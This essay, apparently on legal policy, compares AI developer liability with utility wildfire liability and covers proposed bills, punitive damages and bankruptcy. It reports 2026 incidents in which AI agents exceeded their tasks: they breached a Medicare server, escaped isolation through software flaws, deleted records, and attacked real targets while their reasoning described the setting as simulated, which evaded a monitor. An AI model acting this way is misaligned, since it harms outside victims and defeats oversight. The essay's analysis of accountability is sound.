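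OpenAI had asked the agent that entered the Medicare portal to research medical spending, not to take part in a hacking exercise. The agent found a way to run its own instructions on the agency's server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

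These incidents are weaker evidence of what happens when ordinary customers use the models, because the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their public products. But the outsiders had not agreed to take part in the tests, just as a homeowner does not agree to live below a worn power line.

### Tracing the cause

Fire investigators can start where a fire began and look for the equipment that caused it. This can be slow, as the dispute over the Eaton fire showed, but the evidence is at the site, where the state can collect it.

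*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI agent leaves evidence in two places. The victim can see the intrusion but not whose model was behind it. The company that hosts the model has detailed logs linked to a customer's account, but it does not know which of its many sessions caused the harm. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI.

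Other victims did not notice the intrusions, including the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July. The Medicare breach took place on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody there noticed the email until the next day.

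In these cases the victims depended on the likely defendant to search its own records and tell them what it found. OpenAI has not always done so promptly. According to Nolan (2026), it did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters had reported it.

Chocron and colleagues propose linking an agent to an account without waiting for the company to investigate. An authority would plant a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, in something the agent is about to read, and the company would search its logs from that moment for the phrase. If an operator rewrites incoming text to remove such phrases, the authority would plant details that the agent needs for its task. The method works only while the agent is active, so it could not have helped with a breach that nobody noticed. It also requires the company to keep logs and search them honestly.

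Where logs survive, though, they can be better evidence than anything a fire leaves behind. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and changed what the model saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. A court could use such experiments to decide which precaution would have prevented the harm, whereas no one can rerun the Camp Fire with a new hook. A duty to preserve and disclose logs may therefore matter as much as the choice of liability rule.

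### Developers, deployers, users and copies

Utilities sometimes share blame. Cox Communications and three contractors helped pay for San Diego Gas & Electric's 2007 fires. Responsibility for harm from AI is likely to be divided much more often, because one company may train a model, another may build a product on it, and a customer may decide what the product does.

Criminals can also combine different developers' products. Chocron and colleagues cite an attacker who used Anthropic's Claude Code together with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to hack several Mexican government bodies. The attacker is the obvious defendant but probably could not pay for serious damage, and each developer could argue that the other's model had done the essential part.

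Responsibility was easier to assign in the 2026 incidents because the developers were running their own models. Even so, Anthropic traced the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

Many agents' actions can also combine to cause harm even when each is reasonable by itself and none is decisive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "diffuse causation". If all the agents belong to one company, it can pay for the combined harm, but if they belong to several, a court needs a rule for dividing the damages. The court must also know whose agents they were, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that tying agents to accountable humans has to come first.

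Developers of open-weight models differ most from utilities. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately, so its developer has no logs of that use. The developer also cannot switch off the copies, whereas a utility can cut the power to a dangerous line. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that a developer might still be liable if terrorists used a modified copy to build a biological weapon. But he sees no plausible claim against the developer that released the model if the release merely helped some competitors catch up, and the added pressure led another developer to rush out a dangerous model.

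### Precautions that nobody has worked out

PG&E's fast-trip settings prevent most of the fires that vegetation would otherwise start on high-risk days. AI developers have some comparable safeguards in the environments where their models run. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, and says its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

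Those measures have limits. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring methods reviews a model's written reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

Nobody has an equally dependable way to fix the model itself. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the company could not find a single cause in the training. In one exercise that recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is progress, but the problem is not solved, just as a utility would not have solved its wildfire problem if it still left its most dangerous lines live on 30% of windy days.

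The western states protect a utility that follows an approved plan. If AI developers had the same protection, a regulator could require isolated test computers and check that a developer has them, but it could not yet write down what would make the model safe. Following the plan might therefore excuse the developer from the most important part of the work. Weil makes a related argument for strict liability, which gives companies a reason to look for precautions that no rule yet requires.

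### Who can inspect

The California commission can send investigators to a tower and demand the company's maintenance records. It needs qualified staff to use that power well, and for a decade it had no wildfire prevention specialist.

Outsiders usually need an AI developer's cooperation to examine it. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate its incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. OpenAI also had outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI did not release incident logs when a member of Congress asked for them, according to Casar (2026).

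The US government showed through export controls that it can force a model off the market, but finding out what a model did requires a different power. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Australian government's inquiry into the Medicare breach, found that developers know the most about their models' behaviour and that OpenAI's disclosure had been inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise developers who refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, with legislation expected in 2027.

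Until a regulator has such powers, a prudence review like California's would be risky to copy. California presumes that a utility with a safety certificate acted reasonably, and this is hard to rebut because the utility holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. The same presumption would be even harder to rebut for an AI developer, which would hold nearly all of the evidence.

### Losses without a history

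Wildfire losses are hard to forecast, but California has had enough fires for the Earthquake Authority to estimate the cost of a once-in-a-century year. A fire also has physical limits, since it stops when it runs out of fuel.

Data on small fires help in estimating the risk of large ones, because a small grass fire and the fire that destroyed Paradise begin in much the same way. The 2026 incidents provide no comparable basis for forecasting an AI catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the breach of a statistics portal is evidence about the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. Many copies of a model can also run at once in different countries, so a single flaw could cause losses in many places on the same day.

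*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as an example of damages that insurers could feasibly cover in full or for the most part. That is close to the $21 billion planned for the original Wildfire Fund. An AI disaster of that size might be manageable with arrangements like California's, if the parties could agree on the contributions. But Reti and Weil argue in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) that traditional insurance will not work for the most extreme risks.

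### Harm that no court could compensate

After the worst fires, there were still survivors to compensate, courts to hear their claims, and customers and taxpayers who could contribute. An AI disaster that killed most people, or destroyed the institutions that enforce judgments, would leave no one to receive, award or fund compensation. Weil points out in an online comment that dividing liability among several companies does little good if "no one is alive to sue or be sued".

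Liability deters a company's owners by threatening their money, so it gives them no further reason to prevent a disaster in which they would lose everything anyway. This limit applies to every form of liability, however rich the defendant. The owners also want to survive, but their own lives are a small part of what is at stake.

Weil proposes charging companies for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, causing each $100,000 in harm. A jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the victims, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Courts would have to relax their usual rules, which require malice or recklessness and discourage awards so far above the actual loss.

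The punitive damages also depend heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02%, the damages would fall to $200 million. Weil accepts that juries would find this probability hard to estimate, but says regulators must make similar estimates before a failure has revealed anything about the system.

His proposal fails if catastrophes come without smaller warnings, as he acknowledges. The 2026 incidents suggest that at least some warnings will come, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". But developers found many of these incidents by searching their own logs. A company that expected to pay billions for a near miss would have a strong reason not to look, unless the law also required it to search and report. Only precautions imposed in advance could prevent a disaster that came without warning.

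## Strict liability or legal protection for AI developers

Two bills written in 2026 would apply opposite rules to the same kind of AI disaster. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote a model bill called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which would make developers pay for a catastrophe no matter how careful they had been. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, usually called SB 3444, would have excused a developer that published its safety plans, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 3444 stalled in committee. Victims still depend on tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, which courts have barely begun to apply to AI agents.

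### What a victim has to prove now

Most claims would rest on state law. To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. To win a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the model counts as a product and had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning.

In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warned developers that they could already be liable for large damages if they neglected the safety practices of leading companies. They were much less certain how courts would treat harm caused by people who misuse a model, and thought states might differ.

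The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted would have a fairly strong negligence claim against Anthropic, which had failed to cut the test off from the internet. Hugging Face might find it harder to sue OpenAI, which could argue that it had taken the usual care and that its agents escaped through unknown software flaws.

Claimants have at least one encouraging product liability precedent. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a claim proceed that a chatbot had contributed to a child's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court reasoned that the app could be a product because the complaint was about its design, not the ideas it expressed. But the ruling only allowed the case to continue. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a companion to the model bill, includes a finding that courts have applied product liability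 to software and AI inconsistently.

Hacking by an AI agent is harder to fit into existing law. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent acted on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). An employer normally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if it supervised them well. A developer is not liable for its model in the same way, because a model is not a legal person and so cannot commit a legal wrong. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed charging companies for near misses, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

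Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that judges could adapt centuries-old liability principles to AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

The Trump administration is relying on this unsettled law instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". But the White House's March 2026 policy framework opposed holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum. The two positions conflict when a customer gives an agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into someone's computer to complete it. Few precedents settle who should pay in such a case or how careful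 a developer must be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

### Why the utility rule does not carry over

California's courts held private utilities strictly liable because their lines serve the public, they have delegated public power, and they can spread losses through their prices. No court appears to have tested this argument on an AI developer, so applying it to one is an inference from the utility cases.

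AI developers most resemble utilities in serving the public. A popular model has far more users than the thousand or so households on the power line that burned the Barhams' property. But courts do not apply inverse condemnation to supermarkets and carmakers, which also have millions of customers. They have applied it to utilities that were doing the state's work.

AI developers have no powers delegated by the state. They can't force landowners to sell to them, and none has a monopoly that the state protects. Without such privileges, there is little reason to treat a private company as if it were the government. There would be more reason if a state took over an AI company, but liability would then do less good. *The Limits of Liability* (Weil 2024) points out that the law shields many governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

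The loss-spreading argument is also weak, because customers can leave a developer that raises its prices. Edison could not prove that it was unable to spread its losses, but an AI developer could make a better case by pointing to its competitors.

Even if a court accepted all of these premises, inverse condemnation would help only some victims, because it covers damage to property and an AI-assisted epidemic would mainly kill people.

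A more suitable basis is the old rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A company that blasts rock must pay for the damage however careful it was. The model bill's findings list three features of these activities: a high risk of grave harm, a risk that reasonable care cannot remove, and a small number of businesses that profit. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often consult, has a similar test, but one criterion is whether the activity is in common usage, not how many businesses profit from it.

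The 2026 incidents support the claim that care cannot remove the risk, since Anthropic's pre-release checks missed the danger and the company could not find a single cause in the model's training. The evidence of grave harm is thinner, because no model has yet caused a catastrophe. Common usage may be the largest obstacle, because many people use AI models every day, while few use explosives. One answer is that many people use the models but only a handful of companies train frontier ones, just as many people drive on roads that a few specialists blasted through rock. A court could decide either way. The model bill, if enacted, would remove the doubt by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

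### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The bill is short, and any state could adopt it. Its main terms are as follows.

| Question | Term in the model bill |
|---|---|
| Which developers? | Those that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a frontier model |
| Which models? | Those with abilities in at least two areas, such as language and planning, that are capable of causing catastrophic harm |
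| Which harms? | At least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| Which defences does it rule out? | That the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design |
| What if several developers contributed? | Victims can recover the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain, which can then seek a share from the others |
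| What can victims do? | Sue alone or as a class, within six years of discovering the injury |
| What can the state do? | Seek court orders and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit for harm to infrastructure |

The developer would be liable even if it had followed standard industry practice. Customers, universities, cloud providers and businesses that build products on a model would owe nothing under the bill, although other laws could still apply to them. Developers could not use contracts to make these businesses cover the damages or to force victims into private arbitration.

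The bill counts deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over 12 months toward a catastrophe, so 100 separate deaths caused by chatbots could trigger strict liability. Below the threshold, victims would have to prove fault or a defect, as they do now. A developer whose models caused 99 deaths would therefore face a much more lenient rule than one whose models caused 100, which would give victims and developers a strong reason to dispute whether the last few deaths count.

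The bill applies to a parent company that has day-to-day authority over the development or release of models. That is stricter than the rule that may let Berkshire Hathaway avoid PacifiCorp's debts in Oregon, but a parent could avoid coverage by leaving these decisions to its subsidiary.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the case for the bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. This is a good argument for strict liability, but it also supports giving victims access to that evidence, and the bill does not require developers to keep logs or hand them over. Victims would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that its model caused the harm.

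The bill also does not require insurance or a minimum level of assets. A developer could owe $500 billion under it and be able to pay only a tenth of that, so the judgment-proof problem would remain.

### Charging for harms that nobody could pay

Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to address losses that a lawsuit could not fully compensate. In the 2024 interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* on AXRP, he says these losses include human extinction and the collapse of the courts. They also include a disaster that leaves the courts standing but exceeds what any company or insurer could pay, such as one that kills a million people.

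In his drug trial example, the extra award equals the expected cost of the catastrophe the company risked. But if smaller harms are also uncertain, the award has to be larger to deter fully.

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million a year. The same flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident would cost the developer an expected $500,000 a year. To make the developer fully account for the catastrophe risk, a court would have to add $10 billion to that award, because a 1% yearly chance of paying $10 billion is an expected cost of $100 million a year.

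A precaution that halved both risks would then be worth about $50 million a year to the developer instead of $250,000, and this incentive would not depend on anyone surviving the catastrophe to sue.

However, the proposal works only if the developer can pay $10 billion. The award in this example is also 200 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional.

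### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several smaller changes. The 2025 AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim that individuals, groups of victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring. The bill would not require particular precautions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*.

After the hacking incidents of 2026, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Roll Call, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

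Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is harder to prove than negligence. If that is the test, many victims would gain little in civil court, because state law already lets them sue for negligence. The bill would mainly make clear that hacking laws apply to companies whose agents break into computers. Stanciuc describes a test that victims could meet more easily, under which a developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills.

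The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act goes further. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, without formally introducing it. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This is the closest federal proposal to the strict liability that California's utilities face.

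The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Most Republicans at the September hearing were more worried about falling behind China. Hawley, who chaired it, said that when a recklessly made product does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

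### Illinois SB 3444 and the utility safety certificate

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, OpenAI had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills before it supported this one.

SB 3444 covers many of the same disasters as the model bill, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The second category closely matches the gap that Weil described, which SB 3444 would have turned into an explicit protection for developers.

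A California utility with a safety certificate also gets a legal advantage in return for planning ahead. The table compares the two.

| Question | California safety certificate | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan? | The utility | The developer |
| Who approves it? | The state | Nobody |
| What else must the company do? | Have a board safety committee, tie executives' pay to safety, and report to the commission | Publish a report on each new model, summarising its own risk assessments |
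| How often must it qualify? | Every year | At each release, unless it foresees no material difference from a model it has already evaluated |
| Can it withhold parts of the plan from the public? | The state reviews the plan before approving it | Yes, to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information |
| What does it gain? | A presumption that it acted prudently, and usually a limit on what it repays to the Wildfire Fund | No liability for the harms the bill covers |
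| What defeats the protection? | Serious doubt about its conduct, for the presumption. Conscious or wilful disregard for safety, for the limit | Intent or recklessness, or failure to follow the plan before release |
| Who bears the loss if the protection holds? | The Wildfire Fund and customers, after the utility has paid victims | The victims and their insurers |

The last row contains the most important difference. SB 3444 would have prevented many victims from recovering anything from the developer. It resembles other western states' wildfire laws more than California's, but in those states someone has to approve the utility's plan. It would also have excused more than Wyoming's law, which lets victims sue for gross negligence.

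The bill also requires little of the plan itself. A developer must summarise its tests, its danger thresholds and the steps it "may take" if a model reaches one. It must state "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so a plan to use none would satisfy that clause. The bill does not set a maximum level of risk for release.

Another weakness is that a developer has to follow its plan only "prior to the release" of the model to keep the protection. The plan must describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the protection doesn't depend on whether it does so. A developer could apparently stop monitoring the day after release and remain protected, unless a court considered that reckless. An equivalent rule for utilities would require safety checks on a power line only when it was built.

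SB 3444 offers two other ways to qualify. A developer that has a similar safety plan can agree to be bound by safety requirements under the European Union's AI Act, or sign an agreement that lets a US federal agency evaluate its models. The European option is more substantial because the developer does not set all the requirements itself. The federal option brings in outside experts, but the developer only has to give them access, not pass their tests, so it could release a model that alarmed the agency and still qualify.

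Official approval would not have solved all of these problems. California, for example, gave certificates to utilities with deficient plans. But an official who has to sign a plan can at least ask for changes, and leaves a record that a court or newspaper can examine later.

The bill never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline four times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026).

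Illinois legislators instead advanced SB 315, which would require yearly audits by outside experts from 2028. The bill applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor had signed it. State officials would enforce the bill, and victims would gain no new right to sue. SB 315 would add the outside check that SB 3444 lacked, but it doesn't settle who pays after a disaster.

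### Objections to strict liability

Critics worry that strict liability would deter useful research. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that it is too early to rely on tort law because the norms of AI development are still forming. He also fears that conflicting state rules would hurt smaller developers. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules could leave a vacuum.

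Unsettled norms are a problem for negligence because a court must know what a careful developer would have done, which strict liability does not require. The model bill also exempts universities and startups that have not trained a frontier model.

The worry that liability will discourage research is more serious when the benefits of the research spread widely. If a model helps scientists find a new drug, its developer collects only a small part of the value, so making that developer pay for all the harm it causes could lead it to do too little research. Subsidising the research is a better remedy than removing liability, which would leave the people who happen to be hurt to bear the losses from work that benefits everyone.

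Competition with China raises a different difficulty, which is enforcing liability against Chinese developers. The model bill would apply to them because it covers any model that people can use from within the state, but an American court might be unable to collect from them. The AI LEAD Act, which is before Congress, has a section on registering foreign AI systems that could make enforcement easier.

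Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for accidents in a customer's product may prefer to sell the finished product itself. Customers would then have fewer suppliers, although the company making the safety decisions would also control how people used the model.

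#### Harm by malicious users

Developers can reasonably ask why they should pay for a terrorist's crime, since a utility would not normally have to pay for a fire that an arsonist started. But the criminal usually cannot pay for mass casualties, and a developer can often make the crime harder through safeguards and monitoring. A developer that never pays for such crimes has less reason to spend money preventing them. In 2023 testimony to senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that existing law would do too little to deter malicious use of AI.

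The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer earns nothing from most copies and cannot withdraw them. The model bill limits the developer's liability to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release. Even this limited liability may stop some companies from releasing such models, as Kahn's article also warns. Whether that would be a loss depends on the model. The rule is meant to discourage the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer of a safer model should face little liability, but it may not be able to tell in advance which kind of model it has.

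#### Concealed incidents

A developer that expects to pay for every harm has a reason to avoid searching its logs for incidents, or even to delete the records. A liability shield such as the one in SB 3444 might in theory encourage developers to be more open. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report that compares ways of handling harm by AI agents, describes immunity as a "carrot" that companies could earn through audits and disclosure.

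A negligence rule creates much the same temptation, because logs can also be used to prove carelessness. A legal duty to keep records and report incidents, with severe penalties for concealment, would address the problem more directly. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately, but it did not specify the consequences for failing to do so. To reward openness, lawmakers could also waive punitive damages, but not compensation for victims, when a company promptly reports its own accident.

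#### Defining reasonable care more clearly

Another option is to keep negligence and define reasonable care more precisely for developers. Courts or regulators could require isolated test computers, live monitoring and secure storage of models. These duties would be useful, and the model bill would leave negligence claims in place alongside strict liability.

Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders. Under a negligence rule, victims bear the losses when a developer has taken every recognised precaution and its model still does great harm that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

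Some critics reply that no form of tort law can handle harms so large. Weil agrees that existing tort law cannot, but argues in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that AI harms are likely to be concentrated and fairly traceable to particular systems and companies. He may be right about concentration, but the 2026 incidents give less support to his claim about traceability, because several victims learned what had happened only when the developer told them.

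### Which rule rewards safety

For a simple comparison using Shavell's rule, suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets might cause a $20 billion disaster, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $100 million a year to society. The table shows the most the developer would pay for it each year, assuming the developer would lose in court if it skipped a precaution that the law or its plan required.

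| Rule | The law or the plan calls for the precaution | Neither calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $100 million |
| Negligence | $200 million | Nothing |
| Protection for following a plan that a regulator approved | $200 million | Nothing |
| SB 3444 | $200 million, but the developer decides what the plan contains | Nothing |

The $200 million is the developer's whole expected liability (1% of $20 billion), which it avoids by complying. Negligence and approved plans can therefore be very effective when courts or regulators know which precautions to require, as they often do for power lines. The right-hand column probably matters more for frontier models, because many of the most valuable precautions don't exist yet. The developer is best placed to invent them, but only strict liability gives it a financial incentive to do so.

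That advantage shrinks once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If the disaster cost $1 trillion, the same precaution would be worth $5 billion a year to society, but at most $250 million a year to the developer under strict liability. Weil's punitive damages could raise the developer's figure only if smaller accidents came first and courts could trace them. Mandatory precautions are still necessary for the worst cases.

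Legal protection for complying with a plan does the most damage when the company writes the plan itself and no outsider checks it, because the company can then protect itself by promising little. SB 3444 fits this description for a developer that does not take the European or federal route. Legal protection is also likely to do damage when it covers dangers the plan never addressed, or continues after the company has learned that the plan isn't working.

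A narrower protection could be reasonable. A regulator might approve a standard for isolating test computers, inspect compliance every year, and presume that a developer that met the standard was not negligent in isolating them. The developer would remain strictly liable for a catastrophe, so it would still have a reason to look for dangers the standard missed. The presumption would matter only for smaller accidents, where victims have to prove fault.

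## What bankruptcy would do after an AI catastrophe

Under any liability rule, a developer can pay victims only what it has. If a catastrophe cost more than that, the claims would probably end up in Chapter 11, as the fire claims against PG&E did. Much of what follows is inference from bankruptcy law and PG&E's experience, because no court has handled such a case for a frontier developer. An AI developer's creditors would start in a worse position than PG&E's because they could not count on a regulated income or equipment that keeps its value.

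### What a young developer could pay

Anthropic disclosed its finances in a November 2026 filing because it planned to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from that filing.

| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion |
| Operating expenses | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $567 million |
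| Net loss, mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes | $23.3 billion |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | $146.6 billion |
| Future spending commitments | $895.4 billion |

Anthropic could probably pay for a $20 billion disaster, roughly the size of the Eaton fire claims, without going bankrupt, but a $500 billion disaster would be far beyond its means. The company might have less than $146.6 billion to draw on, because lenders usually attach conditions to a credit line and could refuse to lend after a catastrophe.

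The spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments that this total excludes. Most of this is not yet debt, because the company pays as it receives the service. But a bankrupt company can cancel contracts that neither side has finished performing, and the supplier then has a claim for its losses.

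### Where injured people would rank

American bankruptcy law would pay a developer's creditors in roughly this order.

| Paid in this order | What the group would include |
|---|---|
| Lenders with collateral | Loans secured on computers or other property, up to its value |
| Costs of the bankruptcy | Lawyers, new loans, and the staff and computing used during the case |
| Certain wages and taxes | Limited amounts that the law puts ahead of ordinary debts |
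| Unsecured creditors | Injured people, insurers, unsecured noteholders, and suppliers with cancelled contracts |
| Shareholders | Founders, employees with shares, and investors |

Injured people would therefore share what was left with the companies that had agreed to supply computing power. If $150 billion remained for unsecured creditors and victims claimed $500 billion, the victims would receive 30% of their claims with no other creditors. If suppliers also claimed $200 billion for cancelled contracts, everyone would receive about 21% of their claims, and the victims would get about $107 billion instead of $150 billion.

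The suppliers' claims could be much smaller than that, because suppliers would normally have to try to resell the computing capacity and the law limits a landlord's claim for the rest of a long lease. In late 2026 other developers would probably want the capacity. But if the catastrophe frightened customers away from AI in general, suppliers might be unable to resell it, and their claims would be largest when the victims also needed the money.

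Anthropic's convertible notes could have a similar effect. Their holders can exchange them for shares, which rank behind victims' claims. After a catastrophe the shares would be worth little, so the holders would presumably keep the notes and rank equally with the victims, unless the notes' terms rank them lower.

### A developer inside a larger company

Google's advertising business could make people harmed by its AI much more likely to be compensated. A corporate division is not a separate legal person, so if Google itself were liable for a model, victims could claim against everything Google owned. By Shavell's reasoning, Google should also take more care because it has more to lose.

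How much victims could collect depends on which corporate entity does the AI work. Wildfire victims may be unable to collect from PacifiCorp's parent, Berkshire Hathaway, and a technology company could likewise run its models through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts, but usually only if the parent abused the legal separation between them.

A company can also try to separate the liability after the harm. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for talc products into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court ended the bankruptcy case in 2023, finding that the subsidiary was not in financial distress because its parent had promised to fund it. A company that had set up a thinly funded AI subsidiary years before any accident, without promising it any support, would be harder to challenge.

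### What creditors could sell

PG&E left bankruptcy with the same power lines and customers. An AI developer's main product is its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and copying the weights costs almost nothing.

They also lose value quickly. Anthropic said in its filing that price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If a case lasted 17 months, as PG&E's did, rivals would probably have released several better models by the end. The creditors would want an early sale, before anyone had finished investigating what went wrong.

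A company selling its property in bankruptcy is supposed to get as much as it reasonably can for its creditors, including the victims. A careful buyer might pay little for the model that caused the disaster, or refuse to take it, while someone who planned to run it without safeguards might pay more.

Suppose one bidder offers $10 billion with no conditions, while another offers $7 billion and promises to keep monitoring the model. In the example above, victims hold five-sevenths of the unsecured claims, so the safer sale would cost them about $2.1 billion. They would have a financial reason to prefer the less careful buyer, and the people that buyer might harm would have no vote.

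A bankruptcy judge does not have to accept the highest bid. Bankruptcy sales commonly allow for "higher or otherwise better offers", and the government could oppose a dangerous sale or forbid it. But the export controls of June 2026, which restricted who could use Anthropic's models, did not specify how an American buyer of the weights would have to safeguard them.

### Who would run the safeguards

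The developer's managers would still have to monitor the model. That would take a lot of money and skilled staff, who could easily find work elsewhere. If Anthropic's revenue halved and its expenses stayed at their third-quarter level, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter, or $51 billion over 17 months. These losses would reduce the money available to victims, because the costs of the bankruptcy case are paid before their claims.

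The company would cut its spending. Training new models would be the obvious thing to stop, but creditors might also question the cost of monitoring old ones. Switching off the dangerous model would be the surest precaution, but it would also end the income from that model. The company could not switch off a model whose weights it had publicly released.

Regulators can still enforce safety law against a bankrupt company, although they generally cannot collect old debts while the case continues. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the US Supreme Court barred bankruptcy trustees from abandoning contaminated property in violation of laws that protect public health. These rules would help only to the extent that lawmakers had already written safety duties for AI models.

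Creditors would have some reason to pay for safeguards themselves. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), a fire spread from a bankrupt company's building while a court-appointed receiver was running the business. The Supreme Court held that the neighbours' claims for the receiver's negligence counted as a cost of the bankruptcy case, which is paid before ordinary creditors' claims. If a model did further harm during its developer's bankruptcy, the new victims could likewise be paid before the old ones. This protection would weaken as the new claims approached the value of the company's remaining assets.

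### Character.AI's bankruptcy

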